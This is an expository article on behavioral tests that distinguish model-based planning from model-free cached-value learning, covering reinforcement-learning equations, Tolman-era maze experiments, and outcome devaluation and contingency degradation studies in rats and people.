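# Behavioral Tests That Distinguish Model-Based from Model-Free Control

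## How cached values and planning predict different behavior

Under model-based control, an animal, person or machine uses a model of its environment to predict the outcome of each available action, then takes the action with the best expected result. Under model-free control, it chooses using values or preferences learned from past reward, without predicting outcomes. A commuter who hears that a bridge has closed and takes another road that morning is using a model, while one who drives to the barrier as usual before turning round is acting on what worked before.

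Both kinds of control usually produce the same action, because actions that were rewarded in the past usually still are. Telling them apart from behavior therefore requires a task in which they produce different actions. The first such tasks came out of a dispute in the first half of the twentieth century over how rats learn mazes. Stimulus-response theorists held that a rat strengthens connections between what it senses and how it moves, while the psychologist Edward Tolman held that it forms a map. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the debate from those mazes through experiments with rats pressing levers for food to brain imaging and computational models of human choice. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of task to artificial agents.

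### A maze with two feeders

The computational models come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to choose actions that maximize its reward over time. A small maze can illustrate the basic terms. From a start box, a left door leads to a left room and a right door leads to a right room. Each room has one passage to a feeder, where the run ends. The left feeder holds ten pellets and the right feeder holds six.

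The start box and the two rooms are *states*, the situations in which a rat has to act. Going through a door or down a passage is an *action*. A *transition* is where an action leads, as when the left door leads to the left room. The transition model, P(s′|s,a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the rat takes action a in state s. The *reward* R(s,a) is what the action brings immediately. It equals the number of pellets only when the rat is hungry. Dolan and Dayan note that the worth of an outcome depends on the subject's motivation, so an experimenter can change the reward without changing the number of pellets, by feeding the rat first.

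At the start box, the rat needs to know the long-run value of each door, which is the reward it can expect if it goes through and chooses well afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in this example. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe two families of methods for estimating these values.

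The model-free family includes temporal-difference learning, which keeps a cached value for each action, Q(s,a), and corrects it after every step:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · δ

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest cached value among the actions available in the next state (zero at the end of a run). The prediction error δ is the difference between the value the step turned out to have and the value the learner had stored for it. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the stored value.

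Suppose all values start at zero and α is 0.5. On the first run to the left, the step through the door brings no food and leads to a room with no stored value, so the door's value stays at zero. At the feeder the error is 10, and the cached value of the left passage rises to 5. On the second run, the step through the door produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of the left door rises to 2.25. The effect of the food thus moves back one step per run. After enough runs through both doors, the left and right passages settle at 10 and 6 and the doors at 9 and 5.4, so the rat goes left. The left door's stored value of 9 does not record that the food was pellets or which room they were in.

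A planner stores the one-step facts instead, and computes the value when it needs it:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over every possible next state. Each door leads to only one room, so the sum has one term, and the values are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the left door and 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the right. If the left door opened into the right room one time in five, the planner would weight each room by its probability and get 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) = 8.28. In the maze as built, the planner and the cached-value learner have the same values and make the same choices, so watching them run it cannot distinguish them.

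Now the experimenter empties the left feeder. She puts the rat directly into the left room instead of the start box and lets it walk down the passage and find nothing. She repeats this until the rat has fully learned that the passage leads to no food, then puts it back at the start.

| | Cached values (left, right) | Choice | Planned values (left, right) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 9, 5.4 | left | 9, 5.4 | left |
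| After visits to the empty feeder from the left room | 9, 5.4 | left | 0, 5.4 | right |
| After one more run through the left door | 4.5, 5.4 | right | 0, 5.4 | right |

The planner's reward entry for the left passage is now zero, so it computes a value of zero for the left door and the rat turns right on its first trial. The cached-value learner has had the same experience, and its value for the passage has also dropped to zero. But it has not gone through the left door since the change, so the door's stored value is still 9 and the rat goes left. That walk produces the error 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, which halves the value to 4.5, and the rat turns right the next time. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need five such walks. A faster learning rate shortens the correction but does not change the first choice, which is why Russek and colleagues call the predicted difference categorical rather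 than a matter of degree or learning speed.

### Train, change, test

In latent learning, outcome devaluation and related tests, the experimenter trains the subject, changes one thing away from the choice point (for example, by emptying a feeder), and then tests the choice before the subject can relearn it.

Each stage guards against a particular mistake. Without enough training, there is no stored value for the change to contradict. If the change happened on ordinary runs from the start box, both kinds of learner would come to avoid the left door, and the experimenter could compare only how quickly they learned to, which varies for many reasons. If the test went on for long with the feeders working, a cached-value learner would update its stored value and behave like a planner. So experimenters count only the first choice, or use an extinction test, in which they deliver no outcomes. Extinction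 itself makes animals respond less, so experimenters also need a comparison, either a second action whose outcome has kept its value or a second group of animals whose outcome nobody changed.

An experimenter can change either a reward or a transition. Emptying the feeder changes a reward, and Russek and colleagues classify latent learning and outcome devaluation as reward changes too. Blocking the left passage would change a transition, as a detour task does. Planning handles both kinds of change because its calculation uses both rewards and transitions. A value cached at the start box reflects neither change until the learner travels the route again.

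A right turn on the first trial is a behavioral signature of planning, meaning a pattern of choices that planning predicts and a rival kind of control does not. It is evidence against a learner that updates its cached values only while walking the maze, but it does not rule out a learner that stores predictions of which states it will visit, or one that replays old experience between trials. Either of these can also produce a right turn. A left turn is even more ambiguous. The rat may be using a cached value, following a habit that involves no stored value, or planning without having properly registered that the feeder was empty.

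### Goals, habits and arbitration by uncertainty

Psychologists distinguished goal-directed actions from habits before the computational distinction reached them. Dolan and Dayan define an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the subject wants that outcome when choosing. A habit is a response learned through past reinforcement that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The usual test is outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, by feeding the rat its fill or pairing the food with illness, and uses an extinction test to see whether the rat still presses.

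Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the distinction between habitual and goal-directed action is the same as the distinction between cached values and planning. A cached value isn't tied to the particular food that produced it, so an animal relying on it will keep pressing the lever after the food is devalued, as psychologists say of habits. Planning, which they describe as a search through a branching tree of consequences, takes into account the specific food and its current value, and so produces goal-directed action. They linked caching to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and tree search to the prefrontal cortex, but acknowledged that the circuits are heavily intertwined.

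The animal data offered some clues about which controller acts when the two disagree. Rats stop pressing for a devalued food after moderate training, but carry on after extensive training. However, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training if they have been performing two different actions for two different foods. The last action before eating, putting the head into the food magazine, also seems to stay sensitive, though Daw and colleagues considered the evidence for this weaker.

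They proposed that the brain follows whichever controller has the more certain estimate. In their model, each controller represents the value of an action as a probability distribution, and the model uses the estimate with the smaller variance. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, not randomness in the reward. If a rat knows that a feeder gives food on exactly half of the rat's visits, it is not uncertain in this sense.

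The two-feeder maze shows why planning has the advantage early on. A single visit to the feeder changes the planned value of the left door at once, whereas the cached value changes only on later runs, so the cache needs more data to become equally reliable. But searching a large tree exactly is impractical, so planning requires shortcuts, which Daw and colleagues modeled as noise that builds up with every step of the search. Looking up a cached value adds almost no noise. The simulated controllers are also designed to allow for changes in the world, which makes old experience less relevant and keeps the uncertainty of both planned and cached values from ever reaching zero.

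After long training with one lever and one food, cached values become more certain than tree search for the lever press, so they control it. Magazine entry is one step closer to the food and needs a shorter search, so tree search remains more certain there. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more states. The cached values then have too little data to become more certain, and tree search controls even the lever press.

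One rule thus reproduces the whole pattern, so it explains much more than the earlier descriptive accounts did. The match is only qualitative, however, because Daw and colleagues used stylized tasks and did not fit response rates. The late shift to habit also comes from the noise they assumed in the search. Lesion studies support the claim that the controllers are separate more strongly than they support the rule that chooses between them. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation despite overtraining, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive to it even after moderate training.

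For some actions, a rat must taste the devalued food before its pressing declines. The standard explanation is that the goal-directed system has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues propose instead that tasting makes the tree's estimates more certain, which lets the tree take over from the cache. Unlike the standard account, their proposal predicts that animals with a lesion that disables the caching system should not need to taste the food first.

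Later accounts have changed the rule for arbitrating between controllers more than they have changed the pairing of goals with planning and habits with caching. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a model in which uncertainty and mental effort affect the competition through a single calculation of benefits and demands, rather than directly. Planning wins when its extra accuracy is worth the time and attention it takes. One controller does not have to win outright, however. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that a weighted mixture of planned and cached values described people's choices better than either alone.

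### Three meanings of "model-free"

The term "model-free" is unambiguous in the two-feeder maze because the cached-value learner trains without a model, contains no model, and uses no model when it chooses. Artificial systems can have some of these properties without the others, but researchers use "model-free" for all three.

The terms "model-based" and "model-free" sometimes describe training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate the transitions and rewards and then plan with those estimates from methods that learn good values or actions directly. It also uses a memory criterion, under which an algorithm is model-free if it needs substantially less storage than the full model would. For example, with 1,000 states and four actions, a complete transition table has four million entries, while a table of cached values has 4,000.

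Elsewhere, "model-free" describes how a system is designed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines model-free agents as those that lack an explicit world model, meaning a built-in component for predicting what the environment will do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that the designers of model-based systems decide where the model sits and how it gets its contents, so both are known. It also notes reports of agents without a built-in model that still developed something like an internal map.

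Behavioral tests aim to identify what a system computes when it chooses, which can't be reliably inferred from its training or components. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats the contrast between planning and acting directly as a consequence of whether an agent learns an explicit model. This is often true, but there are exceptions in both directions. A system can use a model during training to fill in a table of cached values, then only look them up when it chooses. Bush and colleagues found model-based control in an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free training and had no built-in model. Its network contained plans that predicted the effects of its future moves, and altering those plans changed what the agent did.

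Whether such an agent plans depends partly on how planning is defined. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, which introduced this type of agent, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) imagined a network trained to copy a planner's choices almost perfectly, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude it. They judged planning by its effects: how well an agent handles new situations, how little data it needs, and whether extra computation time improves its play. Learned rules of thumb might produce the same effects, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for evidence about the mechanism.

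## Latent learning and shortcuts in mazes

The planner in the two-feeder maze adapts faster than the cached-value learner because it has learned which room each door leads to. In the 1920s many psychologists doubted that rats learn such facts. Edward Thorndike had proposed the law of effect, which Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964) describes as the belief that habits need satisfying rewards to grow stronger. According to Dolan and Dayan, stimulus-response theorists liked to compare learning to the wiring of a telephone switchboard. If reward makes the connections, a rat that wanders through a maze without finding food should learn almost nothing about it.

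Not all behaviorists accepted the law of effect. John Watson, who founded the movement, rejected it and explained maze learning by how often and how recently a rat had made each movement. Tolman recalls in an autobiography, which Ritchie reprints, that he sided with Watson against the law. He agreed that motivation matters to learning, but he could not accept that a pleasant feeling after the run could retroactively strengthen the right connections.

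### Introducing food after days without it

Hugh Blodgett, working at Berkeley, published the first well-known test in 1929. His maze had six T-shaped units in a row. In each unit, one arm was a blind alley and the other led to the next unit. Blodgett ran hungry rats through the maze once a day and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food in the goal box on every run. A second group found none for the first six days and ate only later, outside the maze. These rats found food in the goal box on the seventh day and every day afterwards. A third group first found food on the third day.

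The group that always found food made steadily fewer errors. The other two groups improved little while the goal box was empty. They still made many errors on the run when they first found food, since they couldn't know about it until they reached it. On the following runs, their errors dropped steeply, to about the level of the rats that had found food from the start. Blodgett concluded that these two groups had been learning the maze all along without showing it, and called this latent learning.

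Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 units. One group of hungry rats always found food, one never did, and one first found it on day 11. In Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the third group performs as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik also took food away from rats that had been finding it, and the rats made more errors. Those rats had presumably not forgotten the maze overnight, so an error count reflects how much a rat cares about reaching the goal box as well as what it knows.

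The argument against the law of effect compares rats that had received the same number of rewards. When the late-fed rats began their run on day 12, they had found food in the maze only once, as had the always-fed rats at the start of day 2. The always-fed rats still made many errors on day 2. If the rats had learned only from food, the late-fed rats should have made about as many errors on day 12. Instead, they made about as few as the always-fed rats made that day.

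A simple cached-value learner would do even worse. The effect of the food would move back one step per run, taking about two weeks to reach the first of the 14 units. Some versions of the algorithm speed this up by crediting every recent action at once, but they would also credit entering the blind alleys on the way to the food. A planner that already knew the layout would need to find the food only once.

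Still, the rats found the food on ordinary runs from the start, so the only evidence is how fast they improved. By day 11 the late-fed rats were used to the maze and to being handled, unlike the always-fed rats on day 2. The late-fed rats might have learned more from their first meal because they were calmer.

### Sated rats that pass food and water

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, avoided this problem in an experiment they reported briefly in 1940. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each session, so neither was worth much to them. After each run, the experimenters moved the rat to a cage with other rats, whichever arm it had entered. Each rat made four runs a day for a week, two to each side.

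Spence and Lippitt then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty, which changed what the outcomes were worth without giving the rats another run in the maze. On the first test run, the hungry rats went more often to the food side and the thirsty rats more often to the water side. Calmness and faster learning can't explain this difference, because all the rats had the same training. The companionship at the end of each run can't explain it either, because it followed both arms equally.

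Spence and Lippitt got a different result in a second experiment, published in 1946. They trained thirsty rats with water in one arm of the maze and food in the other. When they later gave the rats water and made them hungry, the rats kept going to the side where the water had been. Spence and Lippitt counted this against Tolman's theory. But the rats might never have paid attention to food while they were thirsty, or they might have known where it was and followed a strong habit anyway. The result shows a limit on latent learning but doesn't show which of these caused it.

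In 1949, Tolman and Henry Gleitman ran an experiment closer to the two-feeder maze with one feeder emptied. They trained rats to find food in both end boxes of a T-maze, then put them directly into one of the boxes and shocked them. On the next run from the start, most of the rats chose the other side. They had never walked from the choice point to a shock, so nothing would have changed a value cached at the choice point.

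### The stimulus-response replies

Stimulus-response theorists first looked for rewards that the experimenters had overlooked. Blodgett's unfed rats found no food in the goal box, but someone lifted them out of the maze there. If a rat dislikes the maze, removal is a reward, and it always comes just after the last correct turn. Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats made somewhat fewer errors as the days went by, which fits this explanation. In 1951, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl similarly found that their rats came to enter fewer blind alleys without any obvious reward.

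This reply is weak because a theorist can find a hidden reward in almost any experiment. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, quotes two textbook writers who admitted that a reward's strength can be fully defined only by how much learning it produces. Using that strength to explain the learning is then circular. They saw a partial way out in the fact that something like food works as a reward in many situations and for many animals. By that standard, anyone who credits removal from the maze as the reward should show that rats will learn some other task to leave it.

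Hidden rewards also don't explain the timing. If removal had been strengthening the correct turns for ten days, the rats should have been making those turns before day 11. So the theorists needed a way for a rat to have a habit and not show it. Clark Hull and Spence had one in incentive motivation. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes their ambition to predict the exact probability of each response from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. In simplified form:

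response strength = habit strength × drive × incentive

Suppose that after ten days, a rat's habit of turning the correct way in one unit of the maze has a strength of 0.6, and its habit of turning into the blind alley has a strength of 0.4. Drive is 1 throughout. With an empty goal box, incentive is only 0.1, so the response strengths are 0.06 and 0.04. The difference is so small that random variation will often make the rat turn the wrong way. Finding food raises incentive to 1 and the response strengths to 0.6 and 0.4, so the rat makes far fewer errors even though neither habit has changed.

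The correct habit could have become stronger without any reward. A rat that enters a blind alley has to come back out and take the other arm, so on every run it makes the correct turn in each unit, and makes it after any wrong one. Watson's principles of frequency and recency would therefore favor the correct turn. Spence eventually held that practice alone strengthens habits in tasks like this. His account accepted Tolman's claim that rats learn without reward, but explained the sudden drop in errors without assuming that a rat predicts where a turn will lead. Blodgett's result is thus strong evidence against a learner that stores only past reward, but much weaker evidence for planning.

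Incentive motivation doesn't explain the 1940 Y-maze experiment so easily, because a general rise in incentive would strengthen both arms equally. Hull's theory addressed such cases with anticipatory goal responses, which are small movements involved in eating, such as chewing and salivating, that a rat can begin before it reaches food. A rat that has met food in the left arm may start to chew slightly when it sees that arm, and to lick slightly when it sees the arm with water. Each movement produces sensations that can prompt the rat to go forward. Hunger strengthens the chewing and thirst strengthens the licking, so a hungry rat that looks into both arms is drawn to the left.

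This reply is ingenious, and it also covers the shock experiment if fear takes the place of chewing. But theorists mostly inferred these tiny movements rather than measuring them. The rats in the Y-maze were also full, so they had little chance to practice eating there. And a response that comes before the food, is specific to food and depends on hunger fills most of the role Tolman gave to expectations. When MacCorquodale and Meehl restated Tolman's theory formally in 1954, they built it from units of three parts: a stimulus, a response to it, and the stimulus that follows. Each unit holds the same kind of information as an entry in a transition model. By then the two sides disagreed more about the rats' internal processes than about what rats could do.

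### How the evidence stood in the 1950s

Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, found psychologists still arguing heatedly about reinforcement almost forty years after Thorndike stated the law. In 1951, Thistlethwaite reviewed the latent learning experiments and sorted them into four kinds. In the first, which included Blodgett's, rats made unrewarded runs before the experimenter introduced food. In the second, rats explored the maze freely before ordinary training began. In the other two, which resembled Spence and Lippitt's experiments, rats passed food or water while either sated or strongly in need of something else.

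Thistlethwaite concluded that latent learning was real, and the overall record supports him. Most of the failures came from experiments where rats had a strong need for something else during training. Howard Kendler and Irving Maltzman disputed his reading of the evidence the following year, and even sympathetic experimenters did not always get the effect. MacCorquodale and Meehl reported in 1951 that they had failed to find Blodgett's result, though their later review of the literature also supported latent learning.

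Textbooks have tended to omit the debate over latent learning. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He objects to the recurring claims that behavioral theories could not explain the experiments and that the experiments proved beyond doubt that reinforcement was unnecessary. He also criticizes the books for presenting Tolman's "cognitive map" as the only possible explanation.

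### Detours and the sunburst maze

If rats learn the layout of a maze, they should be able to use it when their usual route closes. Tolman and Honzik tested this in 1930 with an elevated maze that had three routes to food. The shortest ran straight ahead. A middle-length route left it near the start and rejoined it partway along, and the longest rejoined it only near the goal. Rats learned to prefer the shortest route, and to take the middle one when they found the shortest blocked before the point where the two rejoined.

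In the test, Tolman and Honzik put the block after the junction, where it closed both the short and the middle routes. A rat following its old preferences would turn back at the block and try the middle route next, but most rats took the longest route. Since the block changes a transition that two routes share, a planner would reject both after meeting it once, whereas cached values would change only for the route the rat had just tried. However, the rats did this on open tracks but not in walled alleys. They may have needed to see how the routes joined. If so, they could have been relying on what they saw as much as on memory.

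Tolman also wanted to show that a rat could take a shortcut it had never used. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that if "expects food" at a place means only that a rat will run down the path it was trained on, Tolman's theory differs from stimulus-response theory only in vocabulary. So they redefined the term to mean that a hungry rat expects food at a place if, when the experimenter blocks its usual path and opens others, it takes the one that points straight there.

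The experimenters trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter a walled alley on the far side and follow a path with several turns to the food. A lamp just behind the food box was the only light in the room. After five full runs, they blocked the alley, removed the rest of the path and the food box, and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

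Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) chose path 6. The next most popular was path 1, the outermost path on the food side, with nine rats. Only 9% chose either of the two paths closest to the blocked alley, where rats should have gone if they were repeating a learned movement. The 53 rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose, and every one explored more than one path before running to the end of one.

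Critics suggested that the rats might have learned to run towards the lamp, which would not require a map. Tolman and colleagues replied that a rat on path 6 saw the lamp at an angle of 50 degrees, while in training it had run at the lamp head-on. The view from paths 5 and 7 was much the same as from path 6, but only five rats took either path.

That reply has a problem, because a rat with a slightly inaccurate sense of where the food was should sometimes choose a path next to the right one. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that the psychologists Gentry, Brown and Kaplan made this point when they repeated the experiment in 1947. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took one of the two paths beside the blocked alley. Tolman had suggested that more training would produce more shortcuts, but when Gentry and colleagues gave another group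 nine extra runs, again no rat took path 6.

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) combines 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. The true share favoring the shortcut may be even lower, because the analysis counted ties in the shortcut's favor and failed replications often go unpublished.

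The lamp is a poor explanation for the rats' behavior, although it remains a flaw in the design. When experimenters moved it before the test, rats hardly ever followed it. Duvelle and Grieves found a preference for paths leading to the light in 6% of experiments, all of them with human subjects. People do seem to rely on the light. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built a virtual version of the maze. According to Kim, 20% of their participants took the shortcut when the light stayed above the goal, and 5% did when diffuse lighting replaced it.

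Nobody has found why the 1946 rats behaved differently. They came from strains bred for good or bad maze performance, they had spent 18 days in another maze, and if they first chose one of six shortened paths, the experimenters let them choose again. Duvelle and Grieves consider these and other peculiarities and find that none explains the result, because later experiments reproduced many of them and the rats still did not take the shortcut.

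The failures don't show that the animals lacked a map. When Wilson and Wilson asked participants at the choice point to point to the goal, the groups that rarely took the shortcut were as accurate as the others. A rat facing an unfamiliar array of paths may be frightened or curious, or may sensibly try to get back to the route it knows. Taking the shortcut doesn't prove that an animal has a map either, because it could keep a running total of its turns and distances and use that to head straight for the food. This may be how four blind rats succeeded in one of the few positive replications.

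The sunburst test also requires more than model-based control. The planner in the two-feeder maze would fail it, because a transition model learned from experience has no entry for a path the rat has never walked. To take the shortcut, an animal needs some knowledge of directions and distances, or a landmark to aim for. The detour test requires only knowledge of how familiar paths connect, so it tests more directly whether an animal plans or relies on cached values.

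### The form of the knowledge

Tolman's own idea of a map was less definite than its fame suggests. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that psychologists distort Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps when they read it as early cognitive psychology and a break with behaviorism. The 1946 definition of expectation fits that argument, since it refers only to what a rat does under certain conditions, and many different internal mechanisms could satisfy it.

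Latent learning can also be explained in more than one way. A rat that explores a maze without reward learns something it can use once there is food in the goal box. It might learn which turn leads where, as a planner does, or which places it usually goes on to visit, as in the successor representation. This later proposal can account for latent learning without step-by-step planning. The rat might work out its route when it reaches a choice point, or revise its stored preferences beforehand. Tolman and Honzik's rats ran once a day, so they had most of a day for such revision between finding the food and showing that they knew the way to it.

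## Outcome devaluation and contingency degradation

Outcome devaluation tests whether a rat presses a lever because it expects a particular food. Lever pressing is easier to interpret than maze running, because a rat in a maze may be following landmarks, a map or a habit of turning. With a lever, the rat stays in a small chamber and mainly has to learn that pressing brings food. Researchers later adapted the test for people, simulated agents and language models.

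### The devaluation procedure

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that they did this by repeatedly following a meal of the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

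No rat had pressed the lever and then received a food it disliked, so rats relying on cached values would have pressed equally in both groups. The difference suggests that the rats knew which food the lever produced and took that food's new value into account.

The control group matters because illness alone might make rats press less, by leaving them weak, anxious or less hungry. The control rats had been ill too, and differed only in which food they had come to dislike. Testing in extinction kept the rats from relearning the lever's value. After the test, Adams and Dickinson also let the rats earn food again, and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. If the control rats' aversion had been weaker, they might have pressed more for that reason alone.

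With a single lever, a rat that now dislikes the food may press less without thinking about the lever. The chamber itself can come to signal the food, which may make the rat less active there. Using two levers that produce different foods solves this problem, because a general loss of interest would reduce pressing on both.

Many experimenters use satiety instead of illness. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, for example, rats that had learned to work two levers got an hour of free access to either food pellets or sugar solution in a separate cage. They then had ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. The next day the researchers repeated the test with the other food, which is possible because fullness wears off, while an aversion lasts. They scored each rat with an index:

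devaluation index = (presses for valued food − presses for devalued food) / (all presses)

A rat that presses 60 times for the valued food and 20 times for the devalued food scores 0.5. A score of zero means it pressed equally for both.

### Overtraining in rats

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. An aversion to the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Psychologists took this to mean that pressing began as a goal-directed action and became a habit through repetition.

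Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training produces habits because the rat stops experiencing a link between how fast it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training, the rat's pressing rate varies, and it gets more food when it presses quickly. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences this link. If Dickinson is right, a schedule that weakens the link should produce habits even without long training.

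Interval schedules weaken the relationship between how fast a rat presses and how much food it gets. On a ratio schedule that delivers a pellet for every tenth press, a rat that presses five times as fast gets five times as much food. An interval schedule delivers a pellet for the first press after some time has passed. If pellets become available every ten seconds on average, a rat can't get more than about six a minute, and it can get nearly that many by pressing once a second. Rats become insensitive to devaluation sooner on interval schedules, as Dickinson's account predicts.

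Other findings also count against a simple effect of repetition. For example, rats trained with two actions and two foods remain sensitive to devaluation. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, by contrast, reports a form of lever-press learning in rats that is insensitive to devaluation from the start. The effect Adams found is real, but it depends on the schedule and on how many actions the rat can choose from.

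### Contingency degradation

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. Contingency degradation leaves its worth alone and changes whether the action makes any difference to getting it. Researchers measure that difference with a quantity called ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of food in any second when it presses and no chance otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free food, with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Pressing is still followed by food as often as before, but ΔP is now zero, so the rat gains nothing by pressing. A goal-directed rat should press less, while a rat with a strong habit should keep pressing.

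A drop in lever pressing is weaker evidence of a model after contingency degradation than after devaluation. The rat can still press while it receives free food, so a cached-value learner can learn from experience that waiting yields as much food as pressing. In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson reduced this problem by using two levers that produced different foods and giving only one of the foods for free. The rats cut back mainly on the lever that produced the food they were also getting for free. A higher cached value for waiting would have reduced pressing on both levers.

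In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) point out that the two tests depend on different brain circuits, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. In rats, damage to structures around the hippocampus can abolish sensitivity to contingency degradation while leaving sensitivity to devaluation intact. An animal can apparently know what an action produces without tracking whether the action is still needed to produce it.

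### Overtraining in people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) was the first paper to report that overtraining produces habits in people. In the study, 32 volunteers pressed buttons for chocolates and corn chips while in a brain scanner. An abstract picture signaled which food was available, and rewards followed an interval schedule that averaged ten seconds. Half the volunteers did two eight-minute sessions on one day, while the others did six times as much training, with four sessions a day for three days.

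Each volunteer then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to pressing for three minutes without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other food, although they reported a similar loss of appetite for it. Adams found the same pattern in rats. The groups were small, with 16 and 15 people after Tricomi and colleagues excluded an outlier, but the result was still significant with that person included.

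*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failures to produce habits by overtraining, from experiments run between 2011 and 2016. The last column of this table compares how well the results fit two statistical models, one in which the length of training changes sensitivity to devaluation and one in which it does not.

| Task | People | Training compared | Relative support |
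|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 to 1 against an effect |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 1.4 to 1 for an effect |
| Press keys for coins, some later devalued | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue, same people | 4.0 to 1 against an effect |
| Repeat of Tricomi and colleagues, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 to 1 against an effect |
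| Repeat of Tricomi and colleagues, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 to 1 against an effect |

In the shock experiment, a cue on the left or right of the screen signaled a shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing the pedal on the same side prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other. The noise experiment was similar but used earphones instead of electrodes. It gave the only result that leaned towards an effect of training, but even in that experiment the people with the most training were no less sensitive than those with the least.

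The coin experiment used a version of the slips-of-action task, which is designed to provoke mistakes. People learned by trial and error which key earned a coin when each symbol appeared. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash and said that two of the four kinds of coin would now lose them points. Symbols appeared in quick succession, and people had to avoid pressing the key when a symbol led to a devalued coin. They did this about equally well for symbols they had practiced for three days and symbols they had practiced for one day.

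The repeats of Tricomi's experiment are harder to dismiss because they used nearly the same procedure with more people. In New York, the one-day group averaged 1,897 presses in training and the three-day group averaged 8,642. When tested, both groups sped up for the food they still wanted, by just over 0.4 presses a second. They slowed down for the other food, by 0.24 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.40 in the three-day group, so the extra training had not made people less sensitive to devaluation.

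De Wit and colleagues noted that they had reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a food, while Tricomi and colleagues had given this instruction only on the first day. Tricomi and colleagues' one-day group therefore heard it shortly before the test, but their three-day group heard it two days earlier, which could have made the three-day group look more habitual even if no habit had formed. De Wit and colleagues suspected that this difference was minor, and suggested that the noise and stress of the scanner might have encouraged habits in the original study. But Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment inside a scanner in 2023 and found no effect of training. Pool and colleagues had also found no effect in several laboratories the year before.

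Contingency degradation has not worked better. Molinero and colleagues trained students over three days to press keys for pictures of coins, in 120-second blocks divided into one-second windows. During training, pressing had a 60% chance of reward and waiting was never rewarded, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still had a 60% chance of reward but waiting had a 90% chance, so ΔP was −0.3. Pressing in every window would have earned about 72 rewards per block in either phase, while never pressing would have earned none in training and about 108 in the test.

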